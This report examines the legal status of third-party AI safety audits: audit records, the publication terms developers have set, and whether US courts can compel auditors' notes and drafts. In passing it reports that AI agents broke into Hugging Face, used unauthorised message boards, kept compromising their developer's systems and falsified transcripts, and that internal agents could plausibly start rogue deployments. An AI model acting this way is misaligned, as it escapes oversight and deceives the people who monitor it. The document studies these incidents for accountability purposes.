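# Legal protections and disclosure duties for third-party AI safety auditors

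## What is an AI safety audit, and what records does it leave?

In an AI safety audit, a person or organisation outside an AI company examines its models, records or safety practices. The companies audited, called developers, build "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The best-known developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their auditors include non-profits, consultancies and government testing institutes. Nearly all audits so far have been voluntary, but Illinois will require them for some developers.

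An auditor writes far more than it publishes. By the time a report appears, the auditor holds confidential documents, notes of conversations with the developer's staff, test logs and several drafts, and the developer has its own records of their correspondence. Who else may legally see this material depends on what the auditor was checking, what the auditor and developer agreed, and who is asking.

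### What auditors check

The science journalist Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit. The most developed attempt at a definition is in *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). They define an audit as verifying specific claims, such as how much computing power a company used in training, and evaluating the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it, while at the highest it could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and consider the top two levels not yet feasible. If they are right, auditors today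 mostly see what the developer chose to hand over, so a record of what the auditor requested and received matters nearly as much as the findings.

Many exercises that outsiders call audits would not meet this definition. METR, an American non-profit that has done much of the work in this field, once declined to call its own work auditing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described its early work on the models GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. The term is now used more loosely and covers at least three kinds of examination.

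Some auditors test how a model behaves. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives discrimination, deception and sycophancy as examples of what they may measure. They may also measure how well a model performs dangerous tasks. METR published such an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, on the day Anthropic launched the model. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran pre-release tests and found safety problems that developers then fixed.

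Other audits examine the company. Most large developers have published a safety framework, a document that sets out how they will manage severe risks as their models improve. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explores having an outside party check whether a company follows its own framework. In a similar kind of audit, an outside party reviews a developer's own risk report. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its current models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

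The third kind looks for the causes of an incident. METR and Redwood Research did this in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR wants such investigations to become routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers study the most serious ones, asking what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

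The developers' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), draws a narrower boundary. Its report on third-party assessments leaves out regulatory compliance and broader auditing, and treats outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work. The boundary matters legally because each kind of work leaves different records. A model test mostly leaves logs, a compliance review leaves notes on what named employees said and did, and an incident investigation leaves an account of harm that has already happened, the record an injured person's lawyer would ask for first.

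### Who pays

METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. It is funded by donations and declines any made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments, support that few auditors can count on.

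More commonly, the auditor has a contract with the company it examines. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, sees a conflict of interest in this arrangement. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she recalled evaluators telling her that they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Pooling would address the conflict over fees, but auditors would still need the developer to give them access, even if they worked unpaid.

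### One audit and its records

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a useful example of an audit because METR described the procedure behind it in some detail. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. An audit like this can leave ten kinds of record.

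1. The contract and scope. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements. No participant got a right to approve the industry-wide report. Each could, however, leave the pilot silently at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information. Outsiders rarely see terms like these, since developers usually grant access through bespoke contracts, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

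2. Material received. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Each also supplied non-public information on the models' capabilities, on how staff used and monitored AI, and on the pace of progress. In a separate review, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of an Anthropic report that the public saw only in part.

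3. Interview notes. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says that he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need "access to people, primarily". When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it obtained further evidence both in writing and verbally. An auditor's notes may be the only record of the verbal part.

4. Test logs. METR ran its own evaluations on the models that the companies shared. A test of an agent produces a transcript of its actions and often of its reasoning, and a transcript from an unreleased model is itself confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system in which researchers can view transcripts only from models they have authorisation to use.

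5. Messages with the developer. METR thanked staff at each company for "iterating" on a process that had no template. The emails and chats from that process would show which requests the developer met, which it declined and what explanations it gave.

6. The private report. METR wrote a separate one for each participant.

7. The draft. METR sent participants a non-final "courtesy draft" of the public report one week before the planned publication date, as a notice and not as a request for approval.

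8. The developer's comments. In that week METR made minor edits for accuracy and added information in response to what participants wrote back.

9. Redactions. Participants could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. In the pilot they approved disclosures after the private reports and before METR wrote the public one. METR flagged a removal only if it judged the missing passage highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting detail disappeared without a note.

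10. The published report. It runs to more than 300 pages. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

An auditor's working notes, which financial auditors call working papers, consist of its interview notes, test logs, analyses and internal messages. The developer may never see this part of the audit file.

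### Who wants the records

The developer wants the findings so that it can fix faults, and the underlying notes if it means to dispute a conclusion. Sometimes it also wants to show the audit to others. Brundage and colleagues count "evidentiary support in court" among the benefits of an audit for a developer, since it may help to prove that the company took reasonable care. But if the company relies on a favourable report in court, its opponent may ask how the auditor reached those conclusions.

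Regulators want to know whether a company has obeyed the law and kept its published commitments, and they may want the full report when the public gets a shortened one. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted reports to boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

People suing the developer want evidence of what the company knew and when. A warning in an interview note or private report, dated before an injury, could matter more to them than anything the auditor published. Families and users have already filed many lawsuits over harm they attribute to chatbots.

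The public includes customers, investors, insurers, journalists and other researchers. Most of them need only a conclusion they can trust, but rival auditors need more. Siegel-Singh argues that evaluators should share the results of their work so that others can judge its quality.

### The legal terms

Discovery is the pre-trial stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In federal court, a party may seek any unprivileged material relevant to a claim or defence, provided the request is proportionate to the needs of the case.

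An auditor is seldom a party to the lawsuit, so the demand normally comes as a subpoena, a command to produce documents or testify. A party's lawyer can usually issue one in the court's name. The recipient may object, or ask a judge to narrow or cancel it. Many regulators and legislative committees can also issue their own subpoenas.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but not the facts in those communications. A developer could refuse to produce its email to counsel about a failed safety test, but it could not withhold the test result just because the email discussed it.

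Work product protection covers material that a party or its representative prepares because it expects litigation. It is weaker than a privilege because an opponent can obtain the material by showing a substantial need for it and no way to get its equivalent without undue hardship, although courts guard a lawyer's own opinions much more closely. An audit that a company would have commissioned even if it expected no lawsuit does not fit this category well.

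Waiver is the loss of a protection, most often through sharing. A client who forwards legal advice to an outsider usually gives up the privilege over it. Work product protection generally survives sharing unless the material goes to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it on to one. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but not to legally privileged information. The risk of waiver is one plausible reason for that limit.

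A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model architecture and training methods are obvious candidates. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that this information can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. Trade-secret status lets the owner sue someone who misappropriates the information but gives no general right to withhold it from a court.

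A judge will often instead issue a protective order, which gives the other side the material but limits who may read it and what they may do with it. The order might, for instance, confine a document to the opposing side's lawyers and experts.

The most important of these distinctions for auditors is between a confidentiality agreement and a privilege. A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which the auditor promises not to reveal information voluntarily, and the developer can sue if it does. The contract does not bind a court, so if a plaintiff subpoenas the auditor's notes, the auditor cannot refuse on the basis of the agreement alone. Lawyers commonly add a clause requiring the auditor to warn the developer of a subpoena so that the developer can object in time. A privilege allows its holder to refuse even when a court would otherwise compel disclosure.

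### Candour and concealment

One argument for shielding audit records is that the prospect of disclosure discourages candor. An engineer who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read the interview notes has reason to say little, and an auditor who expects to defend every abandoned hypothesis under oath has reason to write little down. Some of the information is also sensitive. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. That is a good reason to keep material from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator, or from a judge who can impose a protective order.

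But secrecy may also hide bad news and the developer's part in softening it. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely lets a reader tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. METR's pilot shows how that could happen even with a conscientious auditor. A company that quietly withdrew from the pilot would have left no public trace. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise and some of its judgement calls, including a fairly high bar for pushing back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR volunteered all of this and stands by its conclusions, and its published criticism of Anthropic's risk report is evidence that the relationship does not silence it. Still, a reader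 would need the notes, drafts and messages to check those judgement calls.

The evidence of concealment is limited but concrete, while the candour argument, as applied to AI audits, still rests largely on reasoning about how people behave when they fear a lawsuit. In the pilot, METR reported both more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier engagements, so the two can increase together. But the four companies shared information knowing that they could redact whatever they liked and leave without explanation, so this one exercise does not show what they would have shared without those options.

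## What terms have developers set for outside auditors so far?

Outsiders know the terms of audit contracts mainly because some auditors describe the conditions they worked under. The fullest description comes from the investigation that METR and the non-profit Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI in July and August 2026.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face that July, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood was under contract to it. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening.

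The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post on investigating such incidents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

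METR lists several questions that the agreement left out, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the window. A developer that controls the scope has less need to redact, because the auditor never writes about what the scope excludes. However, OpenAI had agreed from the start that METR could tell readers what the scope was.

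METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. It used most of them to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that were far too long for three people. The auditors therefore depended on OpenAI for their tools as well as their evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that METR identified in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it could not rule out misleading analysis from the model.

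The researchers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. They could not pull data from OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the high-level scope and terms. Where it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers something was missing. METR also put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, certifying that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

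### Six drafts in August

METR's timeline appendix shows how much the auditor and developer exchanged before anything was public. The first visit, planned as the only one, ended on the night of 31 July. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI and asked for more. They received the full record of the agents' main message board, about 1.2 million entries, only late on the last day.

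The auditors had written part of a draft on site. On the morning of 1 August, OpenAI, the company they were auditing, sent their outside accounts that draft and supporting material they had collected, including some of their notes. The auditors finished the draft and submitted it that evening, warning that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were.

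OpenAI commented on 2 August. METR returned a heavily revised version the same night, and OpenAI invited the researchers back. On 3 August METR proposed a broader set of data, but offered to proceed without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need much more time to reconstruct the complete record.

The second visit, on 5 and 6 August, led to a longer draft on 7 August, in which METR warned that its transcripts captured only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI checked this with a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. On 12 August it sent METR that result, along with comments, redactions and a further invitation. The next day METR submitted another revision and a list of what it would need to verify a fuller dataset. OpenAI agreed to supply most of the items.

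On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, which it had chosen by a simple text search. METR estimates that it then had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The researchers learned only at this stage that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. They sent drafts on 19 and 21 August, and OpenAI answered with redactions and edits on 20 and 24 August. METR published on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI released its own report, which drew on METR's work but which METR had not seen.

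In all, METR wrote six drafts and OpenAI commented in four rounds. METR twice wrote in a draft that its data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited it back both times. METR says the third visit was meant to address the gap it had noted. An auditor's freedom to describe what it did not see can therefore help it see more, at least when the developer wants a credible report rather than a vague one.

The drafts may now interest people outside the two organisations. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public report.

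METR also disclosed in a footnote that its researchers knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This pressure, which no contract mentions, affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims and praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data when asked.

### How the May report differed

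METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered the internal agents of four companies. METR explains that the companies "approved what non-public information could be disclosed" before it wrote the public version. They could then comment on a courtesy draft but not veto it.

In August, by contrast, OpenAI redacted the draft itself, in three of its four rounds of comment. Under the May process, a company must clear a fact before it reads the public sentence that will contain it, so it has less opportunity to bargain over a conclusion. The August process makes it easier to show readers where text was removed. METR could mark individual cuts in the text, which it had done only selectively in May. A report on four companies can also protect one of them by omitting its name, but this doesn't help when everyone knows whose agents are under investigation.

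### Promises in September, bargaining in October

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised more than either of these arrangements had offered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Both companies were referring to embedded evaluators, auditors whose staff work inside the developer for a long period with access to internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

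OpenAI followed with principles for outside safety assessments on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, counts seven, one of which would give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Reuters summarises others, under which the two sides should agree on scope and access before testing, assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, and developers should be able to protect sensitive information. Assessors' control of their findings conflicts with developers' protection of sensitive information whenever a finding rests on that information.

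Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation matters because of the pressure METR described in its footnote. A right to publish is less useful to an auditor who expects not to be invited back after using it.

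The negotiations went less smoothly than the promises suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October.

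Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

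The accounts of the talks come from unnamed people, but Anthropic's reply confirms approval rights for at least some evaluators. OpenAI's denial covers only the full text. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in other industries, but if the contract defines confidential information broadly enough, the developer gets much of the control that a right of approval would give it.

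### The terms since October

On 15 October Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR and said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Reuters reports that the company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrowly defined work and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the third, which adds access like an employee's and has publication rights similar to the second's.

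The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more afterwards.

Anthropic has disclosed less about Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, although it named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September. Faculty's work is to include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. In October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic then described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

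OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, partly to meet its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The four agreements differ considerably.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually specific about the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and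 Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Disputes go to an OpenAI contact, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It plans two reports and calls its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work "essential" (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's publication terms in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He also records that METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards. METR would set its own priorities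 within the agreed access. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

The table compares the publication terms that the companies or auditors have described.

| Engagement | What the developer can keep out | What the auditor can say about it | Approval needed to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
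| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Any non-public information beyond high-level scope and terms | Marks cuts in agreed wording and states whether others mattered | METR mentions no such right |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Any non-public information about the company | Flags cuts highly relevant to its conclusions on risk | No |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 (Reuters) | Narrowly defined categories | Can question redactions publicly without revealing the content | No |
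| SecureBio at Anthropic (Reuters) | Whatever Anthropic does not approve | Not public | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No, within those limits |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions | Apollo mentions no such right |

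### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Critics of the November programme have mostly compared it with Altman's promise in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule could deter the employees an auditor would most want to hear from, those whose managers do not share their concerns.

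Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can examine and sets different terms for each. The magazine, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz is more favourable, saying that OpenAI chose credible partners and did so voluntarily, but he sees a retreat from the September promise and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

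OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things the assessors have learned informally.

The auditors do not claim to have employee-like access. Transluce says it lacks such access, calls the pilot a first step and intends to follow it with a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. The auditors argue that if readers learn what an auditor asked for, what the developer refused and how that affected the conclusions, they can discount the report accordingly. METR defended its August terms on similar grounds, adding that early outside access to an unfolding incident was valuable and set a good precedent.

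The critics are right about the September promise, by Transluce's own description. The auditors' defence is partly sound, since a limited report with clear limits gives readers more information than no report. It is weakest for the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If Transluce's terms had applied in August, METR could have taken most of its findings to a board committee but not to the public.

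### Four powers over a report

Arguments about "editorial control" often fail to distinguish four powers a developer may have over an auditor's report: checking facts, redacting, commenting on tone, and approving or refusing publication. There is evidence that developers have used the first three.

Fact-checking by the developer has the clearest benefits. When METR doubted that its transcripts were complete, it took 15 messages about the attack and traced three to agents in its data. OpenAI searched harder and traced six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages and found that roughly 30% could be traced. OpenAI also gave METR exact times for 20 of the agents' actions so that METR could test its reconstructed timeline. The check corrected METR's first figure and confirmed that most of the relevant activity was missing from its data.

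Apollo's agreement goes beyond fact-checking by barring Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule sensibly guards against mistakes, since an employee can be wrong about a colleague's project. But it also keeps an engineer's warning out of the report if OpenAI will not confirm it and Apollo cannot prove it. In that case, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined to attest and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

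Redaction has had the most visible effect. METR paraphrased, in curly brackets, some of the reasoning excerpts that did not fit within OpenAI's limit of thirty. It was too unsure of one excerpt's meaning to paraphrase it, so readers have only METR's impression that the agent was uncertain. OpenAI also removed context on how the main model was trained and used. METR calculated that resets of the agents' computing environment had erased 7.5% of their activity after they found the message board, then said that this figure was too high. OpenAI redacted part of the method and the reasons for thinking the figure too high. METR describes these cuts as protecting intellectual property, and none reverses a finding, but they leave readers unable to check some of the reasoning.

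The categories of information that developers may redact vary widely. Anthropic's include customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce extends to "other non-public information", which could cover nearly anything an embedded evaluator learns. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is useful, but it will be hard to enforce when the same passage is both unfavourable and confidential.

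A developer's comments on tone are harder to judge. METR says it changed the August report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but it does not list the changes. Its description doesn't suggest that OpenAI had a right to insist on them. The edits may have made the report fairer, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better, or just gentler. A reader with the six drafts could compare them, and METR's admission about future invitations is a reason to do so. METR described its edits to the May draft as minor.

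Approval is the strongest of the four powers, but there is the least public evidence of its use. Anthropic holds it over SecureBio and reserves it for new evaluators. The people who spoke to Reuters said the companies had sought control but did not describe them blocking a report, and SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. However, outsiders would struggle to detect a refusal. Anthropic lets evaluators in its upper two tiers publicly challenge redactions, but Reuters mentions no such right for a first-tier evaluator whose whole report Anthropic declines to approve.

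## Can a US court demand an auditor's notes and drafts today?

A US court can usually demand an auditor's notes and drafts. Federal law gives auditors no general privilege, so an AI auditor that wants to resist has to rely on a protection that courts developed for lawyers, people preparing for trial, or journalists and scholars.

The Hugging Face investigation is a good test case. Suppose a business harmed by OpenAI's agents sues OpenAI in federal court and wants METR's whole file, including the notes of conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, the analysis of the transcripts, the private report and the six drafts.

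### The subpoena

The plaintiff would begin with OpenAI, because a party to a lawsuit must answer the other side's requests for documents. OpenAI has the private report, the drafts and its own comments on them. It may also have some of the researchers' notes, since it forwarded a batch to their outside accounts on 1 August. METR's objections would do little to keep those copies from the plaintiff.

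To get the rest, the plaintiff's lawyer would serve METR with a subpoena under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 45, after notifying OpenAI, which could raise its own objections. METR would have 14 days to object in writing, or less if the subpoena set an earlier date. If it objected, it could withhold the documents until a judge ordered it to produce them. The dispute would normally go to a federal judge near METR's offices in Berkeley, California, even if the lawsuit were in New York.

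That judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden, and must protect anyone outside the lawsuit from significant expense. The judge may also protect trade secrets and confidential research.

Rule 45 also has a provision that seems suited to independent auditors. A judge may refuse to let a party obtain the opinion of an expert whom neither side has hired, if the opinion does not describe specific events in dispute and comes from a study that no party requested. METR could use this to protect a general evaluation of a model's abilities, but would struggle to use it for the August report, which describes the events in dispute and answers questions that OpenAI had agreed to. Even where the provision applies, a plaintiff can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and paying the expert reasonable compensation.

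### Hiring the auditor through a lawyer

Attorney-client privilege can extend to people who are not lawyers. The leading case is *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which an accountant employed by a tax law firm refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a client. Judge Henry Friendly of the federal appeals court in New York compared the accountant to an interpreter, since accounting is a foreign language to some lawyers. He reasoned that a client who needs an accountant's help to explain his affairs to his lawyer should keep the privilege, but that there is no privilege if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's.

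A developer could use *Kovel* in much the same way. A lawyer advising on liability for a model's behaviour may be unable to interpret thousands of pages of the model's reasoning, and could hire an engineer to explain them. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, explains how to arrange this for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. It recommends that outside counsel hire and direct the testers, that the engagement letter name legal advice as the purpose, and that the developer use a different firm for its ordinary testing. Most courts ask what the primary purpose of a communication was, so tests of general performance are hard to protect even if a lawyer receives the results.

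They add that the developer should show the results to as few employees as possible, and that the safest course is to disclose nothing to regulators or the public. A developer that releases a favourable summary could lose privilege over the findings behind it, because courts do not let a company use some privileged material to its advantage while withholding the rest.

This advice makes sense for a company seeking legal counsel, but an independent auditor can't follow it. People read METR's report because they want METR's opinion, which *Kovel* doesn't protect. The privilege also wouldn't cover the facts. Eichen and colleagues note that an opponent could still question employees about a flaw they learned of only from a privileged report.

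### Audits and expected lawsuits

Work product protection under Rule 26(b)(3) requires a link to expected litigation rather than to legal advice, and normally covers only what a party or its representative prepares. (Rule 26(b)(4) deals separately with experts a party hires for a case.) METR was not OpenAI's representative in any ordinary sense, and it wrote its notes for a report it intended to publish.

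Most federal appeals courts ask whether someone created the document "because of" expected litigation. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, is stricter and asks whether litigation was the primary motivating purpose. Two tax cases show how much courts can disagree about audits under the more common test.

Textron, an aerospace and defence company, kept spreadsheets listing the items on its tax return that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) might challenge, the money at stake in each, and the percentage chance that the IRS would win. Textron's tax lawyers were closely involved in preparing them. The company showed the spreadsheets to its auditor, Ernst & Young, to justify the reserves in its accounts. It refused to give them to the IRS, which had found nine transactions of a kind it regarded as potential tax shelters.

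In *United States v. Textron Inc. and Subsidiaries* (2009), Judge Boudin wrote for a 3–2 majority of the First Circuit that Textron had to hand over spreadsheets it had made to support its financial statements and get a clean audit. The spreadsheets were not protected just because lawyers had helped make them and some of the items in them might end up in court. Boudin also answered the argument that disclosure would discourage careful work. He reasoned that securities law and auditing rules in effect required the papers, so companies would go on preparing them properly without protection.

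Judge Juan Torruella's dissent accused the majority of quietly replacing the "because of" test with a narrower one that asks whether the documents were for use in a lawsuit. The wording of Rule 26(b)(3) gives him some support, since it covers documents prepared "in anticipation of litigation" as well as "for trial". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, so other courts remained free to disagree with the majority.

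The D.C. Circuit soon took a broader view. In a dispute with Dow Chemical over the taxation of two partnerships, the government subpoenaed Dow's auditor, Deloitte, which withheld three documents. One was Deloitte's draft memorandum of a meeting at which its auditors, Dow's staff and Dow's outside lawyer had discussed the prospect of litigation. The government argued that an auditor is not the company's representative and that the memorandum came out of a routine audit.

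Chief Judge Sentelle (2010), in *United States v. Deloitte LLP*, rejected both arguments. He held that protection depended on whether the memorandum contained a lawyer's thinking about an expected lawsuit, regardless of who wrote it down. But he did not protect the whole document, because it might also contain facts or analysis by people who were not lawyers. He sent it back for the trial judge to read in private and decide whether Deloitte could release part of it.

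The two rulings would treat METR's file more similarly than they first seem to. Under *Deloitte*, a paragraph recording an OpenAI lawyer's view of the company's liability might be protected. METR's own reading of the transcripts and most of the six drafts would not be, because they neither record a lawyer's thinking nor respond to a lawsuit. An audit required by statute would have an even weaker claim to protection, because the developer would have to commission it whether or not anyone sued.

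### Reports on data breaches

The closest parallel in existing case law to the Hugging Face investigation is the report a company commissions after hackers break into its systems. Customers sue, the company says its lawyers ordered the report, and a judge has to decide what the report was actually for.

After a data breach in 2019, Capital One had to give its customers a report on the incident by the security firm Mandiant. The bank had hired Mandiant in 2015 to be on call for incidents. After the breach, its outside counsel signed a new letter agreement with Mandiant, but the agreement called for the same analysis as the 2015 contract (Hutnik, 2020, *District Court Affirms Need to Turn Over Data Breach Report*). To protect the report from disclosure, the bank had to show that it existed because of the prospect of litigation and that the bank would not otherwise have had a substantially similar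 one. The 2015 contract made the second point very hard to show. The bank had also shared the report with about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm (Willkie, 2020).

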